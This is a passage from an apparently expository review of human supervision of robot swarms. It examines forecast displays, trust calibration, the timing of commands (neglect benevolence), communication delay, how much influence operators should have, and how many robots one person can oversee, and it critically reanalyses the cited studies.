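The researchers also did not measure situation awareness. People who added drones because the circle was red may not have understood the mission any better than before. The results for the random forecast suggest that this can happen, since it contained no information about the mission but still led to more deliveries.

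The forecasts did not noticeably increase workload. In experiment 1, average ratings were 4.77 with the accurate forecast and 4.74 without one, and the other two comparisons showed no significant difference either. Abioye and colleagues go further and say that workload was equivalent in all three comparisons, but their confidence intervals can't be right. The interval for experiment 1 runs from −0.32 to −0.281, which excludes the observed difference. When the intervals are recalculated from the published averages, without matching each person's two ratings, only experiment 1 meets their standard for equivalence, and only narrowly.

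### Relying on a forecast too much

An operator over-relies on a forecast by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies on it by ignoring it when it is right. Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the forecast is. Abioye and colleagues gave people a trust questionnaire after each mission but discarded the results, because answers to items meant to measure the same thing did not agree well enough.

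Participants' behaviour gives some evidence of over-reliance. With the random forecast, they used 0.88 more drones than with no forecast and paid about £118 more for 40 parcels. In experiment 2A, 5 of the 20 people who left comments complained that the estimates were inaccurate, compared with 1 of 20 in experiment 1. However, few people commented, and anyone who noticed an error only at the end of a mission had already spent the money.

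Making a system more reliable can also make people less likely to reject its mistakes. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 people supervised a simulated drone swarm that recommended whether to collect possible targets. When the swarm was more reliable, people accepted more of its correct recommendations but rejected fewer of its wrong ones. Their trust in the swarm partly explained the change.

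Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and the operator catches 60% of the errors, so 12 get through. If a better swarm makes only 5 errors, but its operator trusts it more and catches only 20% of them, 4 get through. The team makes fewer mistakes overall, but the operator is less likely to catch any error the swarm does make. Where one error could be catastrophic, the operator's catch rate matters as much as the number of errors that get through.

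Explaining the forecast may not solve this either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was correct 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the system had scored each vehicle and what it predicted would happen. In those missions, the students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, although the display contained the information needed to spot the errors.

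Abioye and colleagues propose showing how confident the system is in its forecast. The same 2024 experiment tested a version of this idea by telling about half the students whether the system was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). This information had no overall benefit. When confidence was lower, people rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so they became more cautious but no better at distinguishing the two.

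This is partly because advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following for anyone who can't check it. A warning of lower confidence therefore helps only if it prompts people to check the advice and they can find the error. The paper contrasts this with McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which confidence information did reduce over-reliance. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting it.

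Telling operators why a prediction is uncertain may work better than giving them a confidence rating. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people rejected more bad plans when the display showed what the software agent was uncertain about. A delivery forecast could similarly include a message such as "Two drones have not reported for 40 seconds", which gives the operator something to investigate. No one has compared the two approaches on a swarm.

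General reminders to be careful seem to help little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever people's trust was inappropriate, the system prompted them to take their time and check the display. These prompts did not help people use the system's advice more accurately, but a more transparent display did.

### When a robot predicts its own success

Work on single robots offers a closer parallel to the random forecast. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people supervised a robot that gave an informed prediction of its own success, a random one or none. They trusted the robot slightly more with an informed prediction than with none. They also aborted more attempts when they had a prediction, perhaps because they took it as a sign of how difficult the task was. They adjusted how much they controlled the robot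 themselves to match what it reported.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes several experiments in which robots reported their confidence to a supervisor. One experiment also used random reports for comparison. The paper concludes that informed reports help people to supervise and delegate. In an experiment with a difficult delivery task, trust rose only slightly. The paper interprets this as a sign that people were adjusting their trust to the robot's actual ability and not simply trusting it more because it gave reports.

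Robots can be poor judges of their own progress, however. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tested AI agents that act through a robot body. The agents forecast the final outcome more accurately as a task went on, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had already done, and they were overconfident in most kinds of judgement. An operator who relied on such reports would be falsely reassured, the opposite of the false alarms in Abioye and colleagues' experiment.

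### Too little trust, and too little experience

People can also trust a swarm less than it deserves. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, an online study, people were less willing to rely on a swarm as it lost more members, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets it found. This is a particular problem for collectives, because engineers design them to keep working after such losses. A forecast could help by showing that the mission is still on course, but only if the operator believes the forecast.

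The forecast experiments relied mostly on beginners, who may respond differently from trained operators. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared 27 people with different levels of experience. On average, novices rated their confidence in intervening at 7.0, experts at 6.8 and people with intermediate experience at 4.2, although only 19 people gave ratings. Yet the novices intervened less effectively than experienced people, and in some scenarios the robot did better without intervention.

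Experienced operators might need a forecast less because they can judge progress themselves, or they might use it better because they can tell when it is wrong. Abioye and colleagues leave that question for a future study and suggest running it with people who have at least five years' experience of operating swarms.

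## When should an operator step in, and when wait?

An operator with a good forecast still has to choose when to act. When robots work independently, acting sooner is usually better, because a neglected robot tends to do less and less useful work. But a swarm may respond better to a command if the operator waits before giving it. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called this effect neglect benevolence in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*.

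### How an early command does harm

In Walker and colleagues' simulation, the operator broadcasts one heading to 40 robots, but each robot misreads it because its sense of direction is off. The errors have a standard deviation of 68° or 80°, depending on how one reads the paper's notation. The robots correct these errors by consensus. Every two seconds, each robot replaces its goal heading with the average of its own and its neighbours'.

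The 40 robots sense one another only within 4 m, so they need several rounds of averaging to agree on a heading, and they drift apart in the meantime. If they could all sense one another, one round would give them a common heading, typically 11° to 13° from the one the operator wanted. Four robots that lose contact with the rest can average only their own four errors, which typically leaves them 34° to 40° off. Every new heading command brings back the individual errors, so an operator who keeps correcting the flock can scatter it.

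In *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016) gives an example in which the goal changes while the swarm is moving. If the operator sends the new command at once, the swarm splits and only four robots reach the new goal, but if the operator waits, all the robots reach it.

### A definition and a worked example

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the idea formally. The definition needs the swarm's rules of motion, a measure of performance, a new goal and one command. Suppose the measure is the time taken to reach the new goal. Write x for the swarm's present state, x<sub>τ</sub> for its state after τ more seconds without the command, and R for the time it needs to reach the new goal once it has the command. The state x is neglect benevolent if, for some wait τ greater than zero,

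$$\tau + R(x_\tau) < R(x)$$

A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one state in which waiting shortens the rest of the journey by more than the length of the wait.

Suppose a ring of robots is spreading out from a radius of 10 m to a radius of 20 m. Each robot moves at 0.1 m/s for every metre it has left to travel. The mission then changes, and the operator wants a radius of 14 m, give or take 10 cm.

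| Command given after | Radius at that moment | Further time needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m | 37 s | 37 s |
| 2 s | 11.8 m | 31 s | 33 s |
| 5 s | 13.9 m | 0 s | 5 s |
| 8 s | 15.5 m | 27 s | 35 s |
| 20 s | 18.6 m | 38 s | 58 s |

Robots told to stop at 14 m slow down as they approach it, while robots on their way to 20 m pass it at speed. The operator therefore does best to let them run towards the old goal and give the new command while they are on the way. Waiting until the robots settle is good advice for Walker and colleagues' flock, but waiting until this ring has almost settled is the worst choice in the table, although both are cases of neglect benevolence. The timing also has to be precise, since a command at 6 seconds instead of 5 would raise the total time from 5 seconds to 22.

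Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems, and Sycara describes the result as covering every stable linear system whose rules stay fixed over time. The ring is one such system. The proof shows that there are states in which waiting helps, but not that they are common or that acting too early in them does much harm. Real robots have a top speed and lose contact with their neighbours, so their behaviour is only roughly linear. When the system's equations are known, Nagavalli and colleagues' algorithm computes the best moment to give a command. In Sycara's demonstration with robots changing formation in a room, the best moment was at 20.6 seconds, and a command at 10.0 seconds came too early. Some deadlines, such as a 10-second deadline for the ring, can be met only by waiting before giving the command.

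### Can people find the right moment?

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested this with a swarm that was moving into one formation when the operator wanted another. Operators chose when to send the command, and the researchers compared their timing with the computed optimum. The operators learned to approximate the optimum, and Walker adds that they did so over the course of the experiment.

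People did better with displays that showed the "consensus variables", the quantities the robots are trying to agree on. Sycara explains why people might need this help. We recognise a group by its members moving alike, and robots changing from a circle to an S-shape don't move alike. An operator watching only the dots can't easily tell when the swarm's path passes closest to the new formation.

The task suited learning because it had one old goal, one new goal and a correct answer. An operator of the four colonies rarely sees what an earlier or later command would have done, and the best time to give one varies by chance from run to run.

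*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, 2017) summarises an experiment in which people influenced a swarm, in most trials without an overall view of it. Trained and expert operators showed signs of having learned to leave the swarm alone. They also asked for more readings from the robots' own sensors, the experts most of all. Seeing the whole swarm in the first trial did not speed up learning. Operators therefore seem to learn patience partly through practice, and a novice who can see the whole swarm may still interfere too often.

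A display could estimate how far a swarm has settled. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests using the time since the last intervention, how accurately the robots follow the intended direction, and how well they stay together. Those measures would suit the flock but not the ring, where the operator needs to know how close the robots are to the new goal.

Alternatively, a computer could choose the moment to intervene. Nagavalli and colleagues proposed automated aids for this in 2014. Nagavalli's later thesis, according to Carnegie Mellon University's notice of the defence, presents an algorithm that chooses the order and duration of commands for behaviours based on consensus. The thesis also shows that an adversary could shift the value on which a whole swarm agrees merely by changing when some of the robots update. A system that controls timing can therefore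 influence the outcome without altering any command.

### Ten seconds each way

A radio delay makes timing harder, because the operator sees out-of-date information and sends commands that arrive late. Walker and colleagues tested this by having 21 people steer 40 robots around a 100 m by 100 m area to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could pass over targets without finding them. Participants had a sheet showing which regions held few, some or many targets. They could stop the robots, send a heading, or switch on "constraints" that pulled straying robots back and pushed crowded ones apart.

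After ten minutes of training, each person did the task three times in random order: without delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a predictive display. The display drew a pale shadow where each robot would be after 20 seconds if it kept its heading and its speed of 0.5 m/s. Because the picture was already 10 seconds old, the shadow showed the swarm's predicted position 10 seconds from the present, when a command sent now would arrive. If an earlier command was still on its way, the shadow stopped where the robots would receive it.

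| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of the richest regions (m²/s) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found (p = 0.021) and the coverage (p = 0.007). With the predictive display, neither differed significantly from the results without delay (p = 0.467 and p = 0.196). Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the impediment, but a non-significant difference among 21 people doesn't establish that the two conditions were equal. Going by the averages, the display recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. The paper doesn't report a direct test of the delayed condition with the display against the delayed condition without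 it, which is needed to show whether the display helped.

The result is still encouraging because the prediction was so simple. It ignored interactions between the robots, and probably worked as well as it did because a flock that has agreed on a heading travels in a straight line. The shadows would be much less accurate just after a heading command, when each robot is still turning towards its own misreading of the command. A straight-line forecast would also be no use for predicting which site a colony will choose.

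The evidence for neglect benevolence in this experiment is more mixed. With the delay, people gave fewer commands and their swarms stayed better connected. (Connectivity is zero when a swarm has split and rises as its links strengthen.) Walker and colleagues take this as support for the idea, since fewer commands left the robots more time to agree. But the people without a delay found the most targets, even though they gave the most commands and had the least connected swarms.

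Walker's dissertation summarised the experiment as showing that people who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust. But the original paper divides the missions into three groups by how often people followed a heading command with constraints, and reports that the groups found similar numbers of targets. People who used constraints least covered less ground with six or more robots, but the robots eventually agreed on more of their headings. People who used them most kept the swarm together but steered it less accurately. The experiment therefore shows that timing involves a trade-off, but not whether waiting improves the overall result.

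### The time budget for preventing a failure

To prevent a failure, the operator's command has to take effect before the swarm passes the point where no command can help. The forecast must therefore reach further ahead than all the steps in between:

$$H > t_{\text{data}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{respond}}$$

Here H is the time from the state the forecast is based on to the point of no return, and t<sub>data</sub> is the age of that information when it reaches the operator. If the swarm is still settling after an earlier command, the operator also has to add the waiting time.

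Take the colony that is drifting towards Near, the closer and poorer site, and suppose that nothing can stop it after 150 seconds. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Step | Remote operator, no alert | Operator with an alert and a fast link |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 10 s | 0 s |
| Noticing | 20 s | 5 s |
| Deciding | 15 s | 15 s |
| Sending the command | 10 s | 0 s |
| Colony's response | 60 s | 60 s |
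| Total | 115 s | 80 s |
| Latest useful forecast, from the start | 35 s | 70 s |

Twenty seconds is a reasonable time for someone watching four colonies to notice, given that Durso and colleagues' air traffic controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up a telephone. The colony responds slowly because new supporters of Far, the better site, need 42 seconds to fly there and back before they can recruit others.

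That flight time leaves the remote operator in this example no chance of making a useful forecast. The operator would have to forecast from the colony's state at 35 seconds, before any drone could have returned to report that Far exists. The alert and the fast link give the operator 35 more seconds, which is enough for a first report but probably not for a confident forecast. With both in place, the colony's response takes up most of the remaining time, so a stronger command or a slower decision would help more than a better screen.

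An operator who gets an early warning can still wait to act. In the ring example, an operator who learns of the new goal at once can plan a command for the fifth second, while one who learns of it at 8 seconds has missed the best moment. With a 10-second delay on the command, even the first operator would miss it, and the ring would take 41 seconds. The people who flew Abioye and colleagues' delivery missions without a forecast may have faced a similar problem when they added drones late, at a higher cost.

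### False alarms and late action

Early forecasts are less certain, particularly when the swarm is near a tipping point, so an operator who acts on them will often intervene needlessly. Waiting for certainty makes the operator right more often, but the intervention then has less effect. How long to wait depends on how often the swarm fails when left alone.

Let p be the chance that the colony will fail without help, r the chance that a command rescues a failing colony, and s the chance that a needless command spoils a good decision. If a rescue is worth as much as a spoiled decision costs, stepping in pays when

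$$p > \frac{s}{r + s}$$

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that s is 10%. An early alarm detects 90% of failures but also goes off for 40% of good decisions, and a command given then rescues 80% of failing colonies. A late alarm detects 95% of failures and goes off for only 5% of good decisions, but by then a command rescues just 30%. The operator responds to every alarm. Over 100 decisions:

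| | Early alarm | Late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| *If 40 would fail without help* | | |
| False alarms | 24 | 3 |
| Rescued | 28.8 | 11.4 |
| Spoiled | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Net gain | +26.4 | +11.1 |
| *If 4 would fail without help* | | |
| False alarms | 38.4 | 4.8 |
| Rescued | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Spoiled | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Net gain | −1.0 | +0.7 |

The early alarm is much better when failures are common, despite its 24 false alarms, but responding to it does more harm than good when failures are rare. This suggests that a display for the four colonies should warn earlier on maps where the best-looking site is far from the hub, because colonies tend to get those decisions wrong.

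The threshold for acting on the early alarm also depends on how bad a failure would be. If a failure is ten times as bad as spoiling a good decision, the threshold falls from 11% to about 1%, and the early alarm becomes the better choice even when failures are rare. That weighting applies if the colony might move into a fire, but hardly if it might choose a site slightly worse than the best.

The table leaves out how false alarms affect operators. Walker, reviewing research on automation, notes that people sometimes turn alarms off or fail to consult them when they should. In the case with rare failures, about nine in ten early alarms are false, and few operators would keep responding to them all. A later alarm could then save more colonies than an early one, if operators still respond to it.

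An alarm may also work better if it leaves the choice of action to the operator. Sycara reports an experiment in which people searched for victims with a team of independent robots that sometimes broke down. A panel listing every failed robot helped operators find victims sooner. A queue that sent them to a particular robot helped less, even though the failures were all alike, so the order should not have mattered. Nobody has shown that this holds for swarms, where the operator has to judge the state of the group and may need more direction.

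### How much influence should a person have?

Operators will sometimes make mistakes, so a designer can limit the effect of each command. Wattearachchi and colleagues note that full human control negates a swarm's autonomy, and Crandall and colleagues expected the best level of operator power to lie somewhere between none and total. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) tested this idea on a simulated honeybee colony that had to choose the best site.

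Their operator places beacons on a map. A weak beacon attracts robots that are already exploring nearby. A strong one also sends robots out from the hub, and these ignore any site outside the beacon's range. In simulations with an operator who stubbornly promoted one site, strong beacons could make the colony choose any site, however bad. With weak beacons, the colony more often chose the best site anyway. When the operator tried to attract robots to a good site surrounded by traps, the colony lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones.

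Ashcraft and colleagues then built a module to moderate the strong beacons automatically. It lets only one to five robots leave the hub in a beacon's direction until some return. If the robots die in a trap, no more follow them. The module improved results for two simulated operators. One kept promoting whichever site had looked best at the start, and the colony chose the truly best site in 52% of runs with the module, up from 33% or 34% without it. The other updated its choice from the robots' reports, and the module raised its success rate from 42–46% to 63%.

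It did not work with people. The researchers gave 36 participants a colony of 100 robots and strong beacons. A third of them could have eight beacons active at once, a third could have one, and a third could have one with the module switched on. Each person did three missions of up to about 16 minutes. The map was accurate in one, left out the best site in another, and gave wrong values for most or all of the sites in another. The table shows how many missions out of 12 ended at the best site:

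| Influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong values | Total out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 | 25 (69%) |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 | 22 (61%) |
| One beacon with module | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 (50%) |

The module's users had the lowest success rate, though the differences between the three totals were not significant. Without human help, the colonies chose the best site in 34% of simulated runs, so people seem to have improved the result at every level of influence.

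The best number of beacons depended on whether the map was accurate (interaction p = 0.024). One beacon did best when the map was accurate, and eight did best when it was wrong. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that people with eight beacons explored more and checked the map against the robots' findings, which people with one beacon had less scope to do. With an accurate map there was nothing to correct, and four of the six failures with eight beacons were colonies that never reached a decision. Placing beacons over many sites, or constantly over one, can keep a colony from agreeing.

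These results come from 12 missions in each cell. Only 8 of the 36 comparisons between pairs of cells were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The practical advice is also hard to follow, because an operator who knew that the map was wrong would already have most of what they needed. A designer could instead let operators send a few scouts anywhere to check the map, but limit how many robots they can commit. The module limited both scouting and commitment, and people using it sometimes lacked the influence to break a tie between two similar sites.

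Results from the simulated operators may not apply to real people. Both simulated operators kept placing beacons until the colony decided or time ran out, and only one of them slightly reduced its steady rate. Human participants with eight beacons placed about 20 a minute, although they could have placed 67. The module corrected a fault that was built into the simulated operators but that participants showed only sometimes.

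Ashcraft and colleagues also noticed that participants spent most of their time persuading the colony to settle. They think letting the operator make the final choice would have saved a good deal of time with little change in accuracy. This would give the operator more influence at the end of a decision, when the robots have gathered most of their evidence, without necessarily increasing it at the start.

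The form of an operator's influence matters as well as its strength. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people herded about 20 of 25 simulated agents into a pen when they worked through a helper robot in the manner of a shepherd, compared with about 10 by teleoperation. The advantage did not vary reliably with how tightly the agents kept together.

Sometimes an operator should not intervene at all. Kolling describes an experiment in which 32 people directed a swarm to collect information from targets that appeared at random. On open maps, a simple autonomous swarm did better than the operators. On cluttered maps, where the swarm's standard behaviours are no longer guaranteed to work, the operators adapted and made up for some of the difficulty. An operator therefore has more reason to step in where the surroundings break the assumptions built into the robots'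 rules.

### Better rules leave less to correct

Designers can also reduce the need for intervention by improving the colony's own decisions. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), Cody, Roundtree and Adams compared their original and distance-correcting models, with and without a human operator. Unaided colonies again did much better on hard decisions with the corrected model. When there was an operator, colonies using the corrected model needed less influence from that person, and the teams were 25% more accurate on hard decisions than teams using the original model.

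The paper reports an unaided gain of 57%, evidently in percentage points, since it matches the earlier rise from 6.8% to 64%. If the 25% gain with operators is also in percentage points, we can roughly estimate how much the operators contributed. Roundtree and colleagues found that people using the icon display and the corrected model chose the best site in 81% of hard decisions, so teams with the original model would have done so in about 56%. Operators would then have added about 49 points to the original model's success rate and 17 to the corrected model's. They would have fixed many of the original model's bad decisions, but their teams would still have done worse than colonies running the corrected model without an operator.

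The corrected model also gives the operator more time, because its unaided hard decisions take 2.6 minutes longer than the original's. If the point of no return comes that much later too, the remote operator in the earlier example could use a forecast based on the colony's state at just over three minutes, instead of 35 seconds. By then the drones would have had time to visit Far repeatedly.

However, if Far lies in a danger zone that the drones cannot sense, the corrected model will lead them there more reliably than the original. The operator will then have to stop the colony even though it is working as its designers intended.

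## How many robots can one person oversee?

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. It depends on how often each robot needs attention and how long each interruption lasts. For example, while an operator spends a minute correcting one of four colonies, the other three go unwatched.

### Working out fan-out

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, use a formula that they credit to Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood's 2004 work:

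$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{AT}{IT}$$

Activity time (AT) is the average interval between the moments when a robot needs the operator. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then spends on the robot, including working out what is going on. If a robot needs help every 100 seconds and the help takes 10 seconds, one person can keep ten robots going.

Xu and colleagues applied this to simulated drones that photograph buildings during a seven-minute mission. On average, each drone needs 0.8 launches after recharging per mission (5 seconds of attention each), loses its GPS signal 0.4 times (38 seconds each) and needs 0.4 new routes (51 seconds each). Each drone therefore needs attention for about 40 of the mission's 420 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6 drones.

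The result depends heavily on conditions the researchers chose. With no GPS failures, the same calculation gives 17 drones, and with twice as many failures it gives fewer than 8. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound, because real drones would need help more often and for longer.

It is also an upper bound because drones don't take turns. Suppose that requests for help arrive at random, that the time each one takes varies randomly around the average, and that a drone in difficulty waits until the operator is free. For a long mission, a standard queueing calculation then gives:

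| Drones | Attention they would need, as a share of the operator's time | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 12 s |
| 10 | 94% | 46 s |
| 15 | 141% | 2 min |

Ten drones are within the fan-out, but a drone that lost its GPS signal would wait most of a minute before the operator attended to it. The acceptable delay depends on what the drone might hit.

### Why a collective is different

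The formula suits robots that an operator tends one at a time. Helping a lost drone does nothing for the others, and the drone stays where it is until help comes. A colony keeps deciding without the operator, so it may already have chosen Near if the operator reaches it a minute late. One *investigate* command also affects many drones besides the ten it converts, because those ten recruit others. Finally, the formula treats time without attention as harmful, although a flock that is still settling may do better without a new command.

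For a collective, counting groups makes more sense than counting robots. Suppose each colony's decision takes one minute of the operator's attention in every four. The fan-out is then four colonies, or 800 drones if each colony has 200 and 8,000 if each has 2,000. The operator's job is much the same in both cases, provided the display shows group totals and the commands go to the group.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that designers often pursue this "scale invariance". *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes one way to achieve it. The operator marks important areas on a tablet, and the robots move so that, over time, they divide their time among the areas according to those priorities. If a district has 60% of the priority, the swarm is meant to spend 60% of its time there, whether it has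 10 robots or 100. The researchers tried the method at a military field exercise but had not yet tested its effect on an operator's mental load.

Scale invariance no longer holds when individual robots need care. The number of dead batteries and failed motors grows in proportion to the number of robots, so fan-out still limits the people who deal with these failures.

### Six pilots and up to 15 drones

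Xu and colleagues tested their estimate of 10.6 with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. Each pilot wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of five buildings, with miniature drones moving around them. The drones flew themselves between 532 inspection points. The pilots launched them, rerouted them, and flew a drone by hand when it lost its GPS signal.

Every pilot supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, in an order that varied between pilots. The simulation froze three times per mission for SAGAT questions, and the pilots rated their awareness afterwards on a three-question version of SART.

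| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.67 | 6.1 | 4.83 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

As the fleet grew, the pilots lost track of individual drones well before they lost track of the mission. Xu and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is about 10 drones, but most of the drop in the pilots' awareness of drone status had already happened by that fleet size. A fleet can therefore be within its fan-out while its operator no longer knows which drones are in trouble.

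Pilots also worked differently with 15 drones. One licensed pilot described changing a small fleet's waypoints so that the drones finished the smaller buildings first. With a large fleet, the same pilot had no attention to spare for strategy and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. Xu and colleagues describe this as a shift towards reacting to exceptions, but another pilot coped with 15 drones by placing waypoints before any took off.

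Six people are too few to establish a limit on how many robots one person can oversee, and the paper reports no significance tests. However, the drop from 0.86 to 0.63 is large compared with the differences between pilots, and a test that treats the two sets of scores as separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.02. The difference between 0.63 and 0.61 is too small to be meaningful at this sample size.

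Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Pilots got better at saying which buildings had active drones as the fleet grew (from 0.65 to 0.80). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the display, but with 15 drones and five buildings, a pilot who answered "all of them" would often be right or nearly right. The fall in output per drone may partly reflect some drones running out of work, since the largest fleet covered about 90% of the available points.

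The projection scores have a more serious problem because they don't measure how often the pilots' predictions came true. The pilots had to say which building the drones would finish next and how many drones were likely to stop within a minute. Xu and colleagues marked these answers by whether the pilot's reason fitted the answer, not by what the drones went on to do. On this measure, the projection score for drone status fell from 0.83 to 0.61.

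The model did show the pilots each drone's planned path and the points it had yet to visit. One pilot also wanted to know in advance which surface each drone would start on, to see where to direct attention. Several asked for more planning before take-off, and two suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so that they could monitor and command each group as a unit. Grouping would make the fleet more like a set of small collectives.

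### When the swarm grows or shrinks

Swarms lose robots and gain replacements during a mission. Hunt and colleagues recruited 34 people online to test how such changes affect workload. Each person watched seven-second clips of flocking drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the person had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

The first study, with 16 people, used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people rated their workload the same or lower after a small increase and the same or higher after a small decrease, while their accuracy barely changed. Hunt and colleagues infer that a gradual increase helps people adjust, while a gradual decrease leaves a "workload residue".

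The second study, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16 at once. Changes of four produced a similar pattern in the ratings. With changes of eight or more, the pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. The researchers suggest adding robots a few at a time and using larger changes to remove the lingering effect.

That advice goes further than the evidence. The paper reports no significance tests, and the ratings have a simpler explanation. Someone who has just rated the workload of ten drones as a 4 may give eight drones a 4 out of habit. This habit would produce the same ratings as residue after a decrease and easing in after an increase, and it would disappear when the change was too large to ignore. Hunt and colleagues also predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline. The differences shrank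 instead, yet the researchers count the prediction as supported, arguing that a large change resets the operator.

The task also measures how well people keep track of individual drones. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that a computer could usually report a missing drone, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

Workload depends on more than the number of robots. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch either one self-driving ground vehicle or one drone while up to three others converged on it. People rated their workload higher with the drone (5.4 to 5.8, compared with 4.6 to 4.8 for the ground vehicle) and their awareness lower. Some of the difference may be because the drone task had 14 possible hazard positions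 at three heights, while the ground task had eight on one level.

Wang and colleagues also tested a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was coming from. Awareness of the drone's surroundings averaged 16.0 on SART with camera views alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the cameras were on. Workload didn't change reliably. But the vest used the simulator's data on each hazard, while people with only the cameras had to find the hazards themselves, so the gain may come from having an automatic warning rather than from feeling it through the skin. The participants also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, but the analysis covers only their ratings.

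Nobody in this experiment supervised more than one vehicle, so it can't show how awareness changes with fleet size. It suggests that one operator could oversee fewer drones than ground vehicles, if operators need longer to understand a drone's situation each time it needs attention.

### A hundred vehicles in a training town

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied the programme's final exercise in November 2021, in which their team sent small drones and wheeled robots into a mock town at Fort Campbell. The vehicles had to find coded tags that stood for intelligence, enemies and bombs. Some tags could disable a vehicle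 until a "medic" revived it.

The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't see the vehicles directly. At the start of a shift, the commander loaded a plan the team had prepared and launched it in stages. After that, the commander mostly issued "tactics", such as surveying a building. A central program called the dispatcher could choose suitable vehicles nearby, which then planned their own routes. This arrangement reduces the work per vehicle, but the vehicles aren't a collective like the bee-like colonies, because the dispatcher assigns their jobs.

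Group effects still appeared when the commander launched dozens of vehicles together. The vehicles blocked one another's way, although nobody had programmed them to. Commanders usually waited for such jams to clear on their own. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander intervened earlier, and workload rose. There was no comparison to show whether intervening cleared the jam faster.

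Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload.

| Shift | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|
| 11 November, four shifts with only simulated vehicles | 77 of 1,970 (3.9%) |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors | 70 of 432 (16.2%) |
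| 16 November, remainder | 57 of 1,216 (4.7%) |
| 17 November, midday, in high wind | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders | 0 of 1,046 |
| All other shifts | 97 of 6,267 (1.5%) |
| Total | 377 of 12,181 (3.1%) |

This amounts to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. The commander's activity during the overloads is more informative than the total. The highest score on 16 November came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their jobs or been disabled. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed batteries. In both cases the commander was struggling to establish the swarm's current state, rather than to predict what it would do next.

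The longest overload in the exercise, on 17 November, lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and had little to do with the number of vehicles. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was trying to issue tactics to a small simulated swarm through a faulty system.

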